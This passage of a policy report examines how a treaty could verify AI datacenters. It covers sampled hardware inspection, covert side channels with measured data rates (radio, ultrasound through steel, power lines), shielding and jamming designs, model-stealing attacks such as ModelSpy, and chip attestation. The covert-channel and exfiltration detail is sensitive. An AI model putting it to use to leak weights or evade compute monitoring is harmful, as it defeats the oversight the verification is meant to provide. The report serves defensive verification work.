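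A treaty would need stricter inspection terms than an ordinary security standard. In the general version of SR-10 in Gouvernement du Québec's *Inspection des systèmes ou des composants* (2026), an organisation inspects for tampering at random, at fixed intervals or when something suggests a need, and it decides which components to inspect and how often. That is reasonable when the operator is the likely victim of tampering, but under a treaty the operator is the one suspected of it, so the verifier has to choose the components and the dates.

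Choosing a known-good example raises the same problem. A company checking for counterfeits can get a genuine part from the manufacturer, but in the reference case the manufacturer may be on the prover's side. Comparing the prover's chips with one another reveals any that differ from the rest, but not a change the factory made to all of them. A Chinese verifier could buy Nvidia chips in another country and compare them with those in American datacenters, which might reveal changes made only to chips supplied within the US. An American verifier would find this harder with Chinese chips that are rarely sold abroad.

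A destructive teardown is the most thorough option. Specialists can take the part to their own laboratory and study it for as long as they like, and the prover has to guess what they can detect. MIRI thinks this would deter even attackers who bury a device deep inside a legitimate component. However, it is unsure whether teardown favours the inspector or the cheater overall, and describes its case for teardown as an intuition about what intelligence services can find.

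### Why nobody can yet prove that a chip is clean

A teardown can sometimes prove that a chip contains something it should not, but proving that it contains nothing harmful is much harder. Baker and colleagues list part of this problem as an open research challenge.

The verifier removes the layers of a sampled chip one at a time, scans each with an electron microscope, and then compares the images with the layout the manufacturer has disclosed. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate failures and patent disputes. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. The process is slow, but a laboratory can speed it up by stripping many copies of the chip at once, each down to a different layer.

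If the images match the layout, the verifier knows that the factory built what the layout shows. The verifier also has to establish that the layout matches the design, which engineers write as code in a hardware description language. Baker and colleagues call this step hardware design attestation and list it as an open problem. Analysts can try to reconstruct the circuit from the images, or they can rerun the software that turned the code into a layout. But the software may produce a different layout each time, and running it on a single design can occupy between 20,000 and 100,000 processor cores.

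Even a perfect match between a chip and its design would show only that the chip is what its designer intended. Much research on hardware sabotage assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. In the reference case, both may work for the prover, and the designer could disguise a backdoor as an ordinary circuit among billions of transistors. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small, narrow design behaves as specified, but the method is laborious and hard to apply to complex hardware. Either check would also require the prover to disclose one of its most valuable designs to a rival.

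Some sabotage would be hard to see even with a complete set of images. For example, changes to the doping of the silicon add no circuitry, although Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that targeted scans may detect some subtle, non-digital sabotage. Firmware, the built-in code that starts a chip, can misreport its own contents if it is malicious, so the verifier may have to read it from the physical memory cells.

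The prover would have difficulty hiding a change to a chip's mask, the template for printing its layers. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about such a change. A state could restrict that knowledge to trusted staff, but any of them could still become an informant. The change would also affect every chip printed from the mask, so the verifier would need only one sample if its analysts recognised the change.

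These difficulties strengthen the case for monitoring the boundary around the chips instead of trusting the chips themselves. Inspectors can then look mainly for unexplained antennas, transmitters and fibers, which are easier to recognise than a few suspicious transistors.

### How many machines to inspect

Inspectors cannot open every server, so they have to draw conclusions from a sample. Suppose the prover has altered a share *p* of its devices, and an inspection always recognises an altered one. A device chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the inspectors choose *n* devices, all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one altered device is

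*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the prover has altered 10% of its racks, inspecting ten racks has a 65% chance of finding at least one that was altered. To deter a cheater who keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty would then have to exceed about one and a half times the gain. If only 1% of the racks are altered, a 95% chance of detection takes 299 inspections. The IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear materials from declared facilities. Reaching 90% with 1% of the racks altered would take 230 inspections.

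Real inspectors will miss some altered devices. If *d* is the chance that an inspection recognises one, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *d* × *p*)ⁿ.

If inspectors notice an altered device only half the time, they need 598 inspections instead of 299. The last column of the table below shows the cost if each inspection destroys a $4 million rack.

| Share altered (*p*) | Chance of noticing (*d*) | Inspections for 95% detection | Cost if each destroys a rack |
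|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 | $116 million |
| 1% | 100% | 299 | $1.2 billion |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | $2.4 billion |
| 1% | 10% | 2,995 | $12 billion |

At this price, the reference site's 128 racks are worth about $512 million. Destroying ten would cost $40 million, or 8% of the site's value, for a 65% chance of catching a fairly large violation. Destroying 299 would cost more than twice the value of the whole site. Destructive inspection of entire racks therefore has to be rare, perhaps limited to cases where a milder inspection has already raised suspicion.

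Destroying individual parts is much cheaper than destroying whole racks. If the 72 GPUs accounted for a rack's entire price, each would cost about $56,000, and destroying 299 of them would cost about $17 million. MIRI adds that some of the most important hiding places are in components that are cheap to replace. Inspectors can also repeat non-destructive inspections. If they open ten random racks every three months and the prover leaves its alterations in 10% of all racks, the chance of detection over a year rises to more than 98%.

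The formula is a good approximation only when the sample is small compared with the total. The reference site has 128 racks, so 1% is roughly one rack. Inspecting ten racks would find a single altered one only 8% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require inspecting 122. Sampling is a poor way to find one altered rack. It works better for violations that need many altered machines, or when the verifier can sample a whole national fleet.

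The figure of 598 inspections may also be too low. It relies on inspections being independent, but inspectors tend to miss things for the same reason each time. If they do not know about a particular hiding place, they may miss it in all 598 machines. Giving different teams different methods and keeping some methods secret would help. The verifier also has to prevent the prover from swapping machines after learning which ones are in the sample. Innocent differences between machines, such as a replacement part from another supplier, will complicate the count further.

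The value of *d* is the largest unknown, and measuring it takes an experiment. A skilled team would hide devices in some of a working datacenter's servers, and inspectors who did not know which ones would search for them under treaty conditions. MIRI's proposal, from a three-week research sprint, gives no measured detection rate, and its author expects that states would want to build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on the design. Counting and sealing are routine in nuclear plants, but the claim that inspectors could find hidden hardware in AI servers still rests mainly on argument.

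### Missiles have a signature and models do not

Arms inspectors have sometimes been able to settle a question with one measurement. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring their different neutron emissions, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts.

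An AI agreement could use the form of this test, in which both sides agree in advance on an instrument, a quantity to measure and a result that counts as a violation. But it lacks a suitable quantity to measure. Help Net Security argues that a model's weights and code give no external sign of how the model will behave. An instrument outside the rack may not be able to tell an approved model from an unapproved one of the same size, because their power use and traffic are similar.

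Measuring power draw can help detect a large training run, but Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to verify detailed rules by itself. A switched-off chip also emits nothing that would help an inspector find it, unlike uranium and plutonium, which give off radiation even when not in use.

Nuclear accounting also relies on material being in only one place at a time. If someone removes plutonium from a store, the next inventory will show a shortage, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so every count still balances. Inspectors can therefore use nuclear methods to track chips, but not the models that run on them.

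### Keeping inspectors from spying

The prover has good reason to fear inspectors who stand beside open servers with their own equipment. States have faced similar risks before. Baker notes that some accepted cameras and inspectors near sensitive uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and that the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors come close to missiles and warheads.

Under START, representatives of the host state escorted inspectors throughout a visit and controlled their movements. The host provided some of the equipment and examined the rest for hidden functions. The inspectors could test the equipment against known standards to check that the host had not sabotaged it. In a datacenter, the operator's technicians could also handle all the hardware, so that inspectors could point to a server without touching it.

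Mixed teams protect both sides, because an inspector who wants to plant a device or take a bribe has to do it in front of colleagues from other countries or organisations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a prover may find it easier to trust a third party than a rival state, though a third party may take longer to set up and may lack a major power's intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office employs citizens of other countries.

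Equipment that stays after the inspectors leave poses a greater risk. The prover may suspect that a verifier's camera or network tap contains a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, open design, and that the prover then scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The same sampling formula applies, except that the prover is now inspecting the verifier's devices, which should be far simpler to examine than an AI chip.

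Covers can hide sensitive details while letting inspectors see what they need to check. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their technical features. A datacenter operator could similarly cover screens, labels and proprietary parts while inspectors count processors and cables. However, the operator could also use a cover to hide a forbidden device.

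The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this conflict through managed access. The convention permits challenge inspections at almost any site in a member state. The host may shroud sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit access to some areas, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has withheld is not connected with a violation. A datacenter operator that refused to open a storage cabinet might instead let inspectors weigh it, X-ray it or trace every cable that leaves it.

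The bargain behind managed access also applies to datacenters, but the permission to log off the computers does not. Inspectors at a chemical plant can usually look for banned chemicals without using the computers. In a datacenter, the forbidden activity takes place on the computers, so an inspector may find nothing once the operator has stopped the job and cleared the memory.

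## Blocking hidden communication

Monitoring the boundary of a scalable unit works only if all its data passes through the declared cables, because a network tap records only the traffic on its own cable. If the prover sends instructions to the unit by radio and collects the results through a power line, the tap will record its cable's traffic accurately but miss the hidden job.

Baker and colleagues therefore require limits on side-channel traffic wherever a verifier relies on taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap that two rival states could both accept. It also requires physical isolation of the monitored machines, but leaves that as "a separate challenge". MIRI's Technical Governance Team addressed this in May 2026 with a survey of side channels and a design for suppressing them. The design is meant to limit covert bandwidth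 to a few kilobits per second, because eliminating it would cost far more.

Most published research on side channels concerns a spy who has planted malicious software on someone else's computer. A cheating prover is in a much stronger position because it owns the machines, can alter them before the inspectors arrive, and may be able to place a receiver in the next room. Published records for unmodified computers are therefore a minimum for what a state could achieve.

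### TEMPEST and its products

Intelligence agencies have dealt for decades with machines that leak information. According to MIRI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies discovered that computer screens and their cables gave off radio waves that revealed what was on the screen. The NSA gave the field the codename TEMPEST. In 1985, the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone in a van outside a building could reconstruct a screen's contents with an antenna.

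Van Eck's demonstration used unintended emissions. According to *xLED* (2017), Kuhn and Anderson later showed that software could hide a deliberate transmission in the waves from a video cable. Spies can also add hardware. *USBee* (2016) cites COTTONMOUTH, a USB plug with a built-in radio transmitter that appeared in a leaked NSA catalogue.

Several companies sell TEMPEST products. Some make power-line filters and test them against the NSA's classified specifications, and others build shielded enclosures to the NSA 94-106 specification. MIRI cites tests in which some of these enclosures reduced radio signals by a factor of ten billion across most of the relevant frequencies.

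A treaty could not simply adopt these products. Manufacturers designed them to protect an honest owner from listeners outside, whereas a treaty verifier suspects the owner. An enclosure around a scalable unit also has to let in 1.2 megawatts of electricity and let out as much heat, which makes it much harder to seal than an ordinary secure room. A certificate based on classified American tests would mean little to a Chinese inspector, so the two states would have to agree on measurements both can repeat.

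### How fast data can leak

The table lists the highest rate reported in the sources for each physical path. The rates for paths that use a computer's own parts come mainly from experiments with malicious software. The higher rates require hardware that inspectors might find.

| Path | Using the computer's own parts | With purpose-built hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 8.1 Mbit/s at 20 m from a monitor cable; 300 kbit/s from memory chips, with a range of about 6 m | Hundreds of Mbit/s, as in ordinary Wi-Fi |
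| Light | 4 kbit/s at 20 m from a hard-drive indicator light | 400 Gbit/s through a hidden fiber with standard datacenter equipment |
| Sound in air | 230 bit/s at 11 m | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m; 180 kbit/s at 6 m |
| Sound in metal | No figure found | 17.37 Mbit/s through 6.35 cm of steel |
| Sound in water | No figure found | 4 Mbit/s through layers of steel, water and steel |
| Power lines | 1 kbit/s | Several Mbit/s |
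| Electricity in coolant | No figure found | Hundreds of kbit/s over 2 m (calculated, not measured) |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bit/s at 1.5 m, with many errors | 100 bit/s through 1 mm of aluminium |
| Heat | 0.03 bit/s, or about 108 bits an hour, at 0.5 m | No figure found |

Radio needs attention first because unmodified machines can already leak data quickly this way. In *TrojPix*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the radio waves from a monitor cable by changing the screen image in ways viewers could not see. They reached 8.1 Mbit/s at 20 metres and received a single packet of data at 208 metres. A concrete wall 30 centimetres thick made little difference. Sending a real 10-megabyte file over 10 metres took 41.6 seconds, or about 2 Mbit/s.

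AI servers normally run without monitors, so a treaty could ban video cables from the racks, but it could not ban memory chips. Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos (2022), in *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel*, used the memory of ordinary computers to send data at 300 kbit/s and could still communicate through walls 15 centimetres thick. They tested mainly desktop machines but expect servers to emit equally strong signals.

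The memory attack was the fastest radio leak from unmodified hardware that the author of MIRI's survey knew of, and *TrojPix* is 27 times faster. The best earlier attack on video cables, *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025), reached either 21.6 kbit/s or a distance of 87.5 metres. *TrojPix* raised that rate 375-fold about a year later. Because such records are soon broken, a verifier should not base its limit on the fastest attack published so far.

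A hidden fiber would be far faster than any of these radio leaks. At 400 Gbit/s, it could transmit a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights in 1.4 seconds. Even declared fibers are a risk, because altered hardware could add a signal at a wavelength that the verifier's tap does not detect. Fibers also pick up vibrations, and engineers already use them as microphones over kilometres. MIRI expects that optimised equipment could send megabits per second this way.

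Sound travels poorly from air into metal, but very well within metal. The fastest result in MIRI's survey comes from *A high-performance ultrasonic system for the simultaneous transmission of data and power* (Lawry, Wilt and colleagues, 2013). A version of this system that sent 12.4 Mbit/s through a steel block also delivered 50 watts of power, according to The Engineer's *System uses ultrasound to transmit data through metal*. *Bit loaded PAPR reduction for high data rate through metal* reports up to 14 Mbit/s. Ashdown, Liu and colleagues later investigated ways to go faster in *High-Rate Ultrasonic Through-Wall Communications Using MIMO-OFDM* (2018).

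These experiments were done in favourable laboratory conditions. MIRI notes that the devices sat on clean, flat surfaces with gel between them and the metal. Another team managed only 19.2 kbit/s in a less convenient set-up, with two steel plates separated by 10 centimetres of fluid. Nobody seems to have measured how much data could travel along a working datacenter's racks and cooling pipes.

The figure for electrical signals sent through coolant is even less well supported. MIRI calculated that a two-metre column of treated water could carry about 1.5 Mbit/s, rounded this down to hundreds of kilobits per second, and noted that no one had independently verified the estimate.

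### The Shannon–Hartley limit

A theorem from information theory limits how much data any of these paths can carry, however clever the equipment at either end. In its simplest form, the Shannon–Hartley theorem is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *SNR*).

*C* is the channel's capacity, the largest number of bits per second that can get through reliably. *B* is its bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range it uses. *SNR* is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal power divided by the noise power at the receiver. The base-2 logarithm converts the number of signal levels the receiver can tell apart into bits.

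A small bandwidth, *B*, is enough to make some paths harmless. *ODINI* (2018) studied magnetic signals that escape from computers inside metal cages, using a sensor that covered only 50 hertz. The calculated capacity for desktop and server computers fell from 300 bit/s close to the machine to 30 bit/s farther away. The higher figure implies a signal 63 times as strong as the noise. Even if the signal were a million times as strong as the noise, a 50-hertz channel could carry only about 1,000 bit/s.

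Higher-frequency magnetic fields could carry more data, but metal blocks them. MIRI cites a measurement in which one centimetre of copper let through frequencies below 200 hertz but completely blocked the field by 100 kilohertz. Its design therefore includes no specific measures against magnetic fields or heat, since neither could carry more than the few kilobits per second the design allows.

Radio uses much wider ranges of frequencies, so the verifier has to control *SNR* instead. Suppose a hidden channel can use a range of 1 gigahertz, or 10⁹ hertz, and the verifier wants to hold it to 1 kbit/s. Then

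1,000 = 10⁹ × log₂(1 + *SNR*),

which means that log₂(1 + *SNR*) = 10⁻⁶ and

*SNR* = 2^(0.000001) − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷.

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or about 62 decibels (dB) below it. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

When a signal is far weaker than the noise, the channel's capacity is almost proportional to the signal's power. A signal 52 dB below the noise can carry about 10 kbit/s, and one 42 dB below can carry about 100 kbit/s. If a badly closed door makes the shielding 20 dB worse than the verifier believes, the real limit is 100 times the agreed one.

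### Inspection, shielding, jamming and listening

MIRI's defence combines four measures, on top of the guards and cameras that protect the equipment from tampering. Its author expresses their joint effect as

*SNR* ≤ *P* × *a* / *J*.

*P* is the greatest power a hidden transmitter can use without inspectors or sensors detecting it, *a* is the fraction of that power that gets through the shielding, and *J* is the power of the noise the verifier adds. Inspection and listening reduce *P*, shielding reduces *a*, and jamming raises *J*.

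Inspectors look for transmitters, antennas and fibers that have no legitimate purpose, and take some parts away for teardown. They can also test an enclosure without opening any servers. With the jammer running inside, they walk around the outside with a meter and look for places where the noise escapes.

MIRI proposes shielding each scalable unit with a sheet-metal enclosure and placing more metal between the racks. Ordinary steel is more than adequate, because a millimetre of mild steel stops practically all of a radio signal at 800 megahertz, near the frequency of the memory attack. The signal loses about 9 dB in the first seven micrometres. The weak points are the openings for doors, air, water and cables. MIRI would route these through passages with at least two right-angle bends and cover the vents with honeycomb mesh.

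The metal also stops airborne ultrasound, which loses about 88 dB passing through a steel panel. To stop sound travelling through solids, MIRI leaves air gaps between the racks and puts them on mounts that absorb vibration. The cooling water would also carry sound, so MIRI breaks the water column by letting it fall through open air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure. Grounding the water in the tank also removes electrical signals.

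Hidden communication over power cables is harder to block because the current has to keep flowing. A filter can pass the 60-hertz supply and block most higher frequencies, but it will waste too much power unless it lets through frequencies up to at least ten times that of the supply. Commercial TEMPEST filters typically leave a range of several kilohertz open. MIRI calculates that with 10 kilohertz open, one cable can carry 10 kbit/s if the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 66 kbit/s if it is 100 times as strong. A scalable unit has 64 such cables, which together could carry between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s.

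Filters alone would therefore miss MIRI's target by a factor of at least a hundred. To close the gap, the verifier would add noise to each cable and monitor it for any other signal, which MIRI thinks could reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. At 50 bit/s each, the 64 cables would together carry 3.2 kbit/s, which is most of a 5 kbit/s allowance for the whole enclosure, before counting radio or sound.

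The verifier can convert the light in each declared fiber into an electrical signal at the boundary and then back into new light. No light from the prover's equipment leaves the enclosure, so any extra wavelengths are removed. A unit that only serves users needs a handful of converters, at hundreds of dollars each. A unit that takes part in a large training run would need hundreds, which could cost several percent as much as its servers.

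Conversion cannot remove data hidden in legitimate traffic. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, some leakage is likely to remain even after the paper's proposed tap has cleaned up the messages. The prover could vary the timing or order of messages, hide information in a model's answers, or leave some requests unanswered and blame a hardware fault. To limit these leaks, the verifier has to check the messages themselves.

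The enclosure may also have to hold more than eight racks. For efficiency, many operators process users' requests on one group of chips and generate the answers on another, passing large intermediate results between them. MIRI points out that the smallest working unit may then be a pair of scalable units, although an operator could usually fit both kinds of work into one scalable unit.

Jamming raises the noise level, using one or more jammers inside the enclosure that point at the racks and cover every radio frequency of concern. Their output can be far stronger than the servers' normal emissions without harming the electronics. The noise has to be unpredictable, because a prover that knew its pattern could subtract it and recover the signal. The noise generators therefore need as much protection as an encryption key.

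The jammer would also drown out the verifier's sensors, and MIRI suggests two ways around this. One is to switch the noise off at random for moments so short that a hidden transmitter cannot react in time. This is easier with sound, which takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, than with radio, which takes about 3 nanoseconds. The other is to give the sensor a copy of the noise to subtract. MIRI cites a demonstration with commodity radios that removed 39 dB of noise this way.

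These figures allow a rough check of whether 62 dB is achievable. If subtraction lets the verifier detect any signal stronger than 39 dB below the jamming, a hidden transmitter has to stay at least that far below it to avoid detection. Shielding then has to supply the other 23 dB, a 200-fold reduction, which seems modest compared with the 100 dB that the best enclosures provide.

However, the sum is valid only where the jamming reaches the receiver at full strength. A hidden receiver inside the enclosure gets full-strength jamming and a signal weakened by the wall. For a receiver outside, the wall weakens the jamming as much as the signal, so the ratio between them stays the same. At that ratio, a transmitter 39 dB below the jamming could still send about 180 kbit/s over a 1-gigahertz channel. Shielding helps against an outside receiver only if it reduces the signal to far below the natural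 background noise there. Stopping results from leaving the enclosure may therefore be harder than stopping instructions from entering it, and MIRI's formula does not separate the two cases.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each scalable unit, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of eight racks at $4 million each. The raw steel accounts for only a few hundred dollars. The largest items are probably the power filters and the jamming and listening equipment. The price of the filters is uncertain because manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order. For its lower figure, MIRI doubled the cost of a filter's components to allow for assembly and testing.

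The estimate leaves out guards, inspectors and any hardware they destroy. The design could still be justified even if the estimate is far too low. If the parts cost ten times MIRI's upper figure, they would come to less than 5% of the price of the racks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that states and companies would accept total costs of up to 10%, though costs would ideally be below 1%.

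### Are a few kilobits per second harmless?

MIRI argues that a small leak is tolerable because models are large. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each is 560 billion bits, which would take about 3.5 years to send out at 5 kbit/s. The leak would be even less useful for linking several enclosures in a secret training run. At the same speed, exchanging the gradients for a single training step of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 68 years. Methods that communicate less often would reduce this time greatly, but even sending the 100 gigabytes that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured with DiLoCo would take five years.

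The 3.5-year estimate is for a model that leaks entirely through one enclosure. If 1,000 enclosures held the same model and each leaked a different thousandth of it at 5 kbit/s, the whole model would be out in about 31 hours. That figure is this report's calculation from MIRI's numbers, and MIRI does not discuss the case. With the sixteen enclosures at the reference site, it would take 81 days.

Splitting the model this way helps a thief more than a cheating prover. The prover already owns the approved models that run in every enclosure, so it doesn't need to smuggle them out. A model that it trained secretly inside one enclosure exists only there, and copying it to 999 others would mean sending it past the taps. The prover could avoid this only by loading the secret model everywhere before monitoring began, or by passing it off as an approved one.

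Splitting the transfer across enclosures also doesn't help to smuggle a forbidden model in. An enclosure needs all of the model's weights to run it, so bringing them in at 5 kbit/s takes 3.5 years no matter how many enclosures take part. Wiping the memory at set times would prevent even this, because a 5 kbit/s leak could bring in at most 378 megabytes between weekly wipes.

The obvious defense against the thief's version of the attack is to limit what leaves the whole site. MIRI's design includes an outer perimeter around the datacenter, though its worked example concerns the eight-rack enclosures. If the entire site could leak only 5 kbit/s, adding enclosures would not help the thief, and stealing the model would again take 3.5 years.

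Enforcing such a limit would be much harder around a building than around eight racks. Concrete lets radio through, as the memory and video-cable experiments showed, so the verifier would have to shield the walls or make sure nothing in the hall can collect the leaks and pass them on. The reference site's 19-megawatt supply and its cooling system would also need protection at the boundary.

People can also carry data out past a data-rate limit set at the perimeter. If guards miss a single 1 TB memory card in a year, the leak averages about 250 kbit/s, fifty times the limit, so enforcing the limit depends on searches at least as much as on shielding.

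A limit for each site would also not, by itself, limit the total leakage for a country. A thousand enclosures would fill about 63 sites of the reference size. If a spy service had access to all of them and each leaked 5 kbit/s, it could extract the model in about three weeks. The attack would need hidden transmitters at 63 guarded sites, and discovery at any one of them could expose it. Still, the acceptable rate depends on how many places hold the same secret.

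Valuable information can also be much smaller than a model. At 5 kbit/s, a 10,000-word research report could be sent out in about a minute and a half, even without compression. An adapter, a small file that changes how an existing model behaves, might be 50 megabytes and could be sent in within 22 hours. A prover could use one to turn an approved model into something the agreement forbids.

Whether a slow leak matters depends on how much a hidden job has to communicate. A token takes about 17 bits to identify, so a 5 kbit/s leak carries roughly 300 tokens a second. A scalable unit with 576 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens a second, generates nearly 6 million tokens a second, about 20,000 times as many. The leak is therefore too slow for a large secret chatbot service. But AI agents working on a weapons design or a better training method could process billions of tokens inside the enclosure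 and send out only their conclusions.

Lowering the limit would not solve this problem, because even at 1 bit/s a hidden job could send out almost 11 kilobytes a day, or about 1,800 words. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* identifies this combination of secret computation and tiny messages as the main remaining risk, and says that trying to block every bit is probably futile. It recommends checking how the chips spend their time, so that a job large enough to matter would show up as unaccounted chip time.

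MIRI's figure of a few kilobits per second is therefore low enough to prevent secret training across enclosures, loading large forbidden models and running secret services at scale. A hidden research project could still be useful at that rate, and side-channel defences can only supplement a reliable account of what the chips did.

### Evidence for the design

MIRI's three-week sprint produced a literature survey and cost estimates, but not the prototype that states would need to test. Many of the parts are mature. Militaries use shielded rooms and jammers, factories make power filters, and researchers have demonstrated noise subtraction. But nobody seems to have combined them around a working scalable unit. On the readiness scale used for the reference case, the whole system is still only a design.

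No later test of the complete design appears to have been published. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* still lists the enclosures, the power filters and a hardware demonstration of listening through jamming as open problems. Cankaya wrote both the survey and this later overview, so the overview is not an independent review. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop of about 40 people working on AI verification and says technical demonstrations in the field are in their infancy, held back by a shortage of talent and money.

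Detailed outside criticism of the design is also hard to find. The survey claims that the number of physical channels is finite and that a verifier can cover them all, and it invites readers to prove otherwise. A newly discovered channel would matter if it bypassed the enclosure, as a tunnel or an undiscovered fiber would. Other new channels would not necessarily break the defence, because shielding and noise also work against signals nobody has anticipated.

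Cheap shielding may not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues wrapped a monitor cable in extra metal, a receiver 20 metres away still recovered more than 91% of the bits correctly. A closed steel enclosure should do much better, but only if its doors and vents shield as well as its walls. Zhang and colleagues judge that shielding and jamming reduce the threat without eliminating it, and they prefer to replace the leaking cable with optical fiber.

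The least certain quantity in MIRI's formula is *P*, the power that a hidden transmitter can use without anyone noticing. Engineers can measure the shielding and set the jamming, but *P* depends on how well the prover hides its devices and how well the verifier searches. A trial in which inspectors search for devices hidden by a skilled team could also measure *P*. The team would need to put its altered servers in a real enclosure and record how much data it got out before the inspectors or sensors caught it. Because a sensor that raises an alarm every time a fan fails will not deter anyone, the trial should include the heat, vibration and constant repairs of normal operation.

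If time were short, MIRI would first block the channels that need no hidden hardware. It expects radio leaks from standard components and signals in power lines to be the most serious of these. Operators could add the other defences as manufacturers increased production.

Jamming also raises a legal problem. MIRI treats it as out of scope, but suggests that a metal enclosure might help by keeping the noise inside. US law generally prohibits private companies and individuals from operating radio jammers, even in their own buildings, but exempts the federal government. To use MIRI's equipment, an American datacenter operator would probably need Congress to create an exception or a federal agency to run the jammers. Either arrangement would be more awkward if the devices belonged to a rival state. Each country that joined the agreement would have to check its own radio laws, and engineers would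 have to show that the noise does not disturb nearby phones, aircraft or emergency services.

### Protecting the owner from eavesdroppers

Datacenter owners have their own reasons to want shielding. In 2026, researchers from South Korea, Singapore and China demonstrated ModelSpy, an attack that uses the radio waves from a GPU to work out the structure of the AI model running on it. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) reports that the attack works from up to six metres away with an antenna small enough to hide in a bag. According to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*, ModelSpy recovered the arrangement of a model's layers with up to 97.6% accuracy. This arrangement is much less valuable than the weights, but companies often keep it secret.

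MIRI's enclosure should make such an attack considerably harder. The metal weakens the emissions, the jamming masks them, and the filters keep them out of the power lines. Owners might pay for much of this even without a treaty, which could make the equipment easier to introduce.

The protection does not cover small secrets, however. At 5 kbit/s, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about a twentieth of a second. For verifier machines that handle the prover's secrets, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for much stricter isolation, which it describes as practical because those machines might fill only three racks.

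The verifier's sensors create another risk for the owner. To detect hidden transmissions, the verifier puts a sensitive antenna inside the enclosure, close to the GPUs and behind all the shielding, which is also a nearly ideal position for eavesdropping. Cankaya's draft would allow the sensors to send the verifier only an alarm, and both sides would inspect them to check that they work as specified. The prover would also need to confirm that the sensors do not store signals for someone to collect later. Even an alarm can carry information if the verifier has rigged a sensor to raise false ones in a pattern, so the two states would have to agree on how many false alarms to tolerate before taking the sensor apart.

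## Recording what the machines do

Limiting leaks does not stop a prover from running a secret job whose results are small. To catch such a job, the verifier needs a record of how the chips were used. This record can come from the chips' own reports on their software, taps that copy the traffic on the cables, or sensors that measure the electricity the chips draw.

The rules determine how detailed the record must be. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model, the machine that ran it, and the time. It argues that totals, such as the share of computing time spent on training, reveal little about which model ran or what it was doing. In the reference agreement, that much detail matters mainly for checking the claim that only approved models run.

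### Reports signed by the chip

Chip makers offer trusted execution environments (TEEs) for cloud customers who want to process private data on someone else's computers. A TEE is a protected area whose contents the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), the chip encrypts data before sending it to memory, using a key that no software can reach. It also keeps a running record, called a measurement, of the software it loads.

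The chip can prove its measurement to a remote party through a procedure called attestation. As the machine starts, the chip takes this measurement by computing a hash of each program before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. If a single bit of the file changes, so does the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The remote party sends the chip a fresh random number so that an old report can't be reused. The chip signs the random number and the measurement with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The remote party then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

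At the reference site, a verifier could use attestation to check that a server had started the approved software and loaded the approved model, without seeing the weights. Nvidia's H100 and later chips already support attestation. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for private AI services that rely on the same idea. Gloria Z sees this as an opportunity, because companies that want to sell private AI will pay for much of the engineering a treaty would need. The main cryptographic alternative, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

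Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification*, a guide for customers, warns that attestation is a snapshot. Attestation does not show that the same software is still running an hour later, or that the software does what its publisher claims. The protection also does not extend beyond the chip. Gloria Z gives the example of an AI assistant that runs in a protected environment and has a valid attestation, but sends every prompt to a model on another company's servers.

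Physical attacks can also defeat the protection. In 2025, academic researchers published attacks that broke the guarantees of widely used TEEs from Intel and AMD. These attacks require physical access to the machine, which its owner has and most criminals don't. A prover that extracts a chip's signing key can sign false reports that pass every check. *Lucid Computing*, a page from the research training programme MATS, still lists as a topic for investigation what an attacker with physical access can achieve.

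Fixing these flaws would not make the chips acceptable to a rival. Lucid tells customers they need to trust only the chip vendor's cryptography. For a Chinese verifier checking an American datacenter, that means trusting Nvidia, Intel or AMD to vouch honestly for their own country. A vendor working with its government could certify a false key or leave a backdoor in the design. An American verifier would have the same worry about Huawei. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore treats every chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made it domestically. Gloria Z is more hopeful about TEEs, but also thinks their biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit.

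### Building the rules into the hardware

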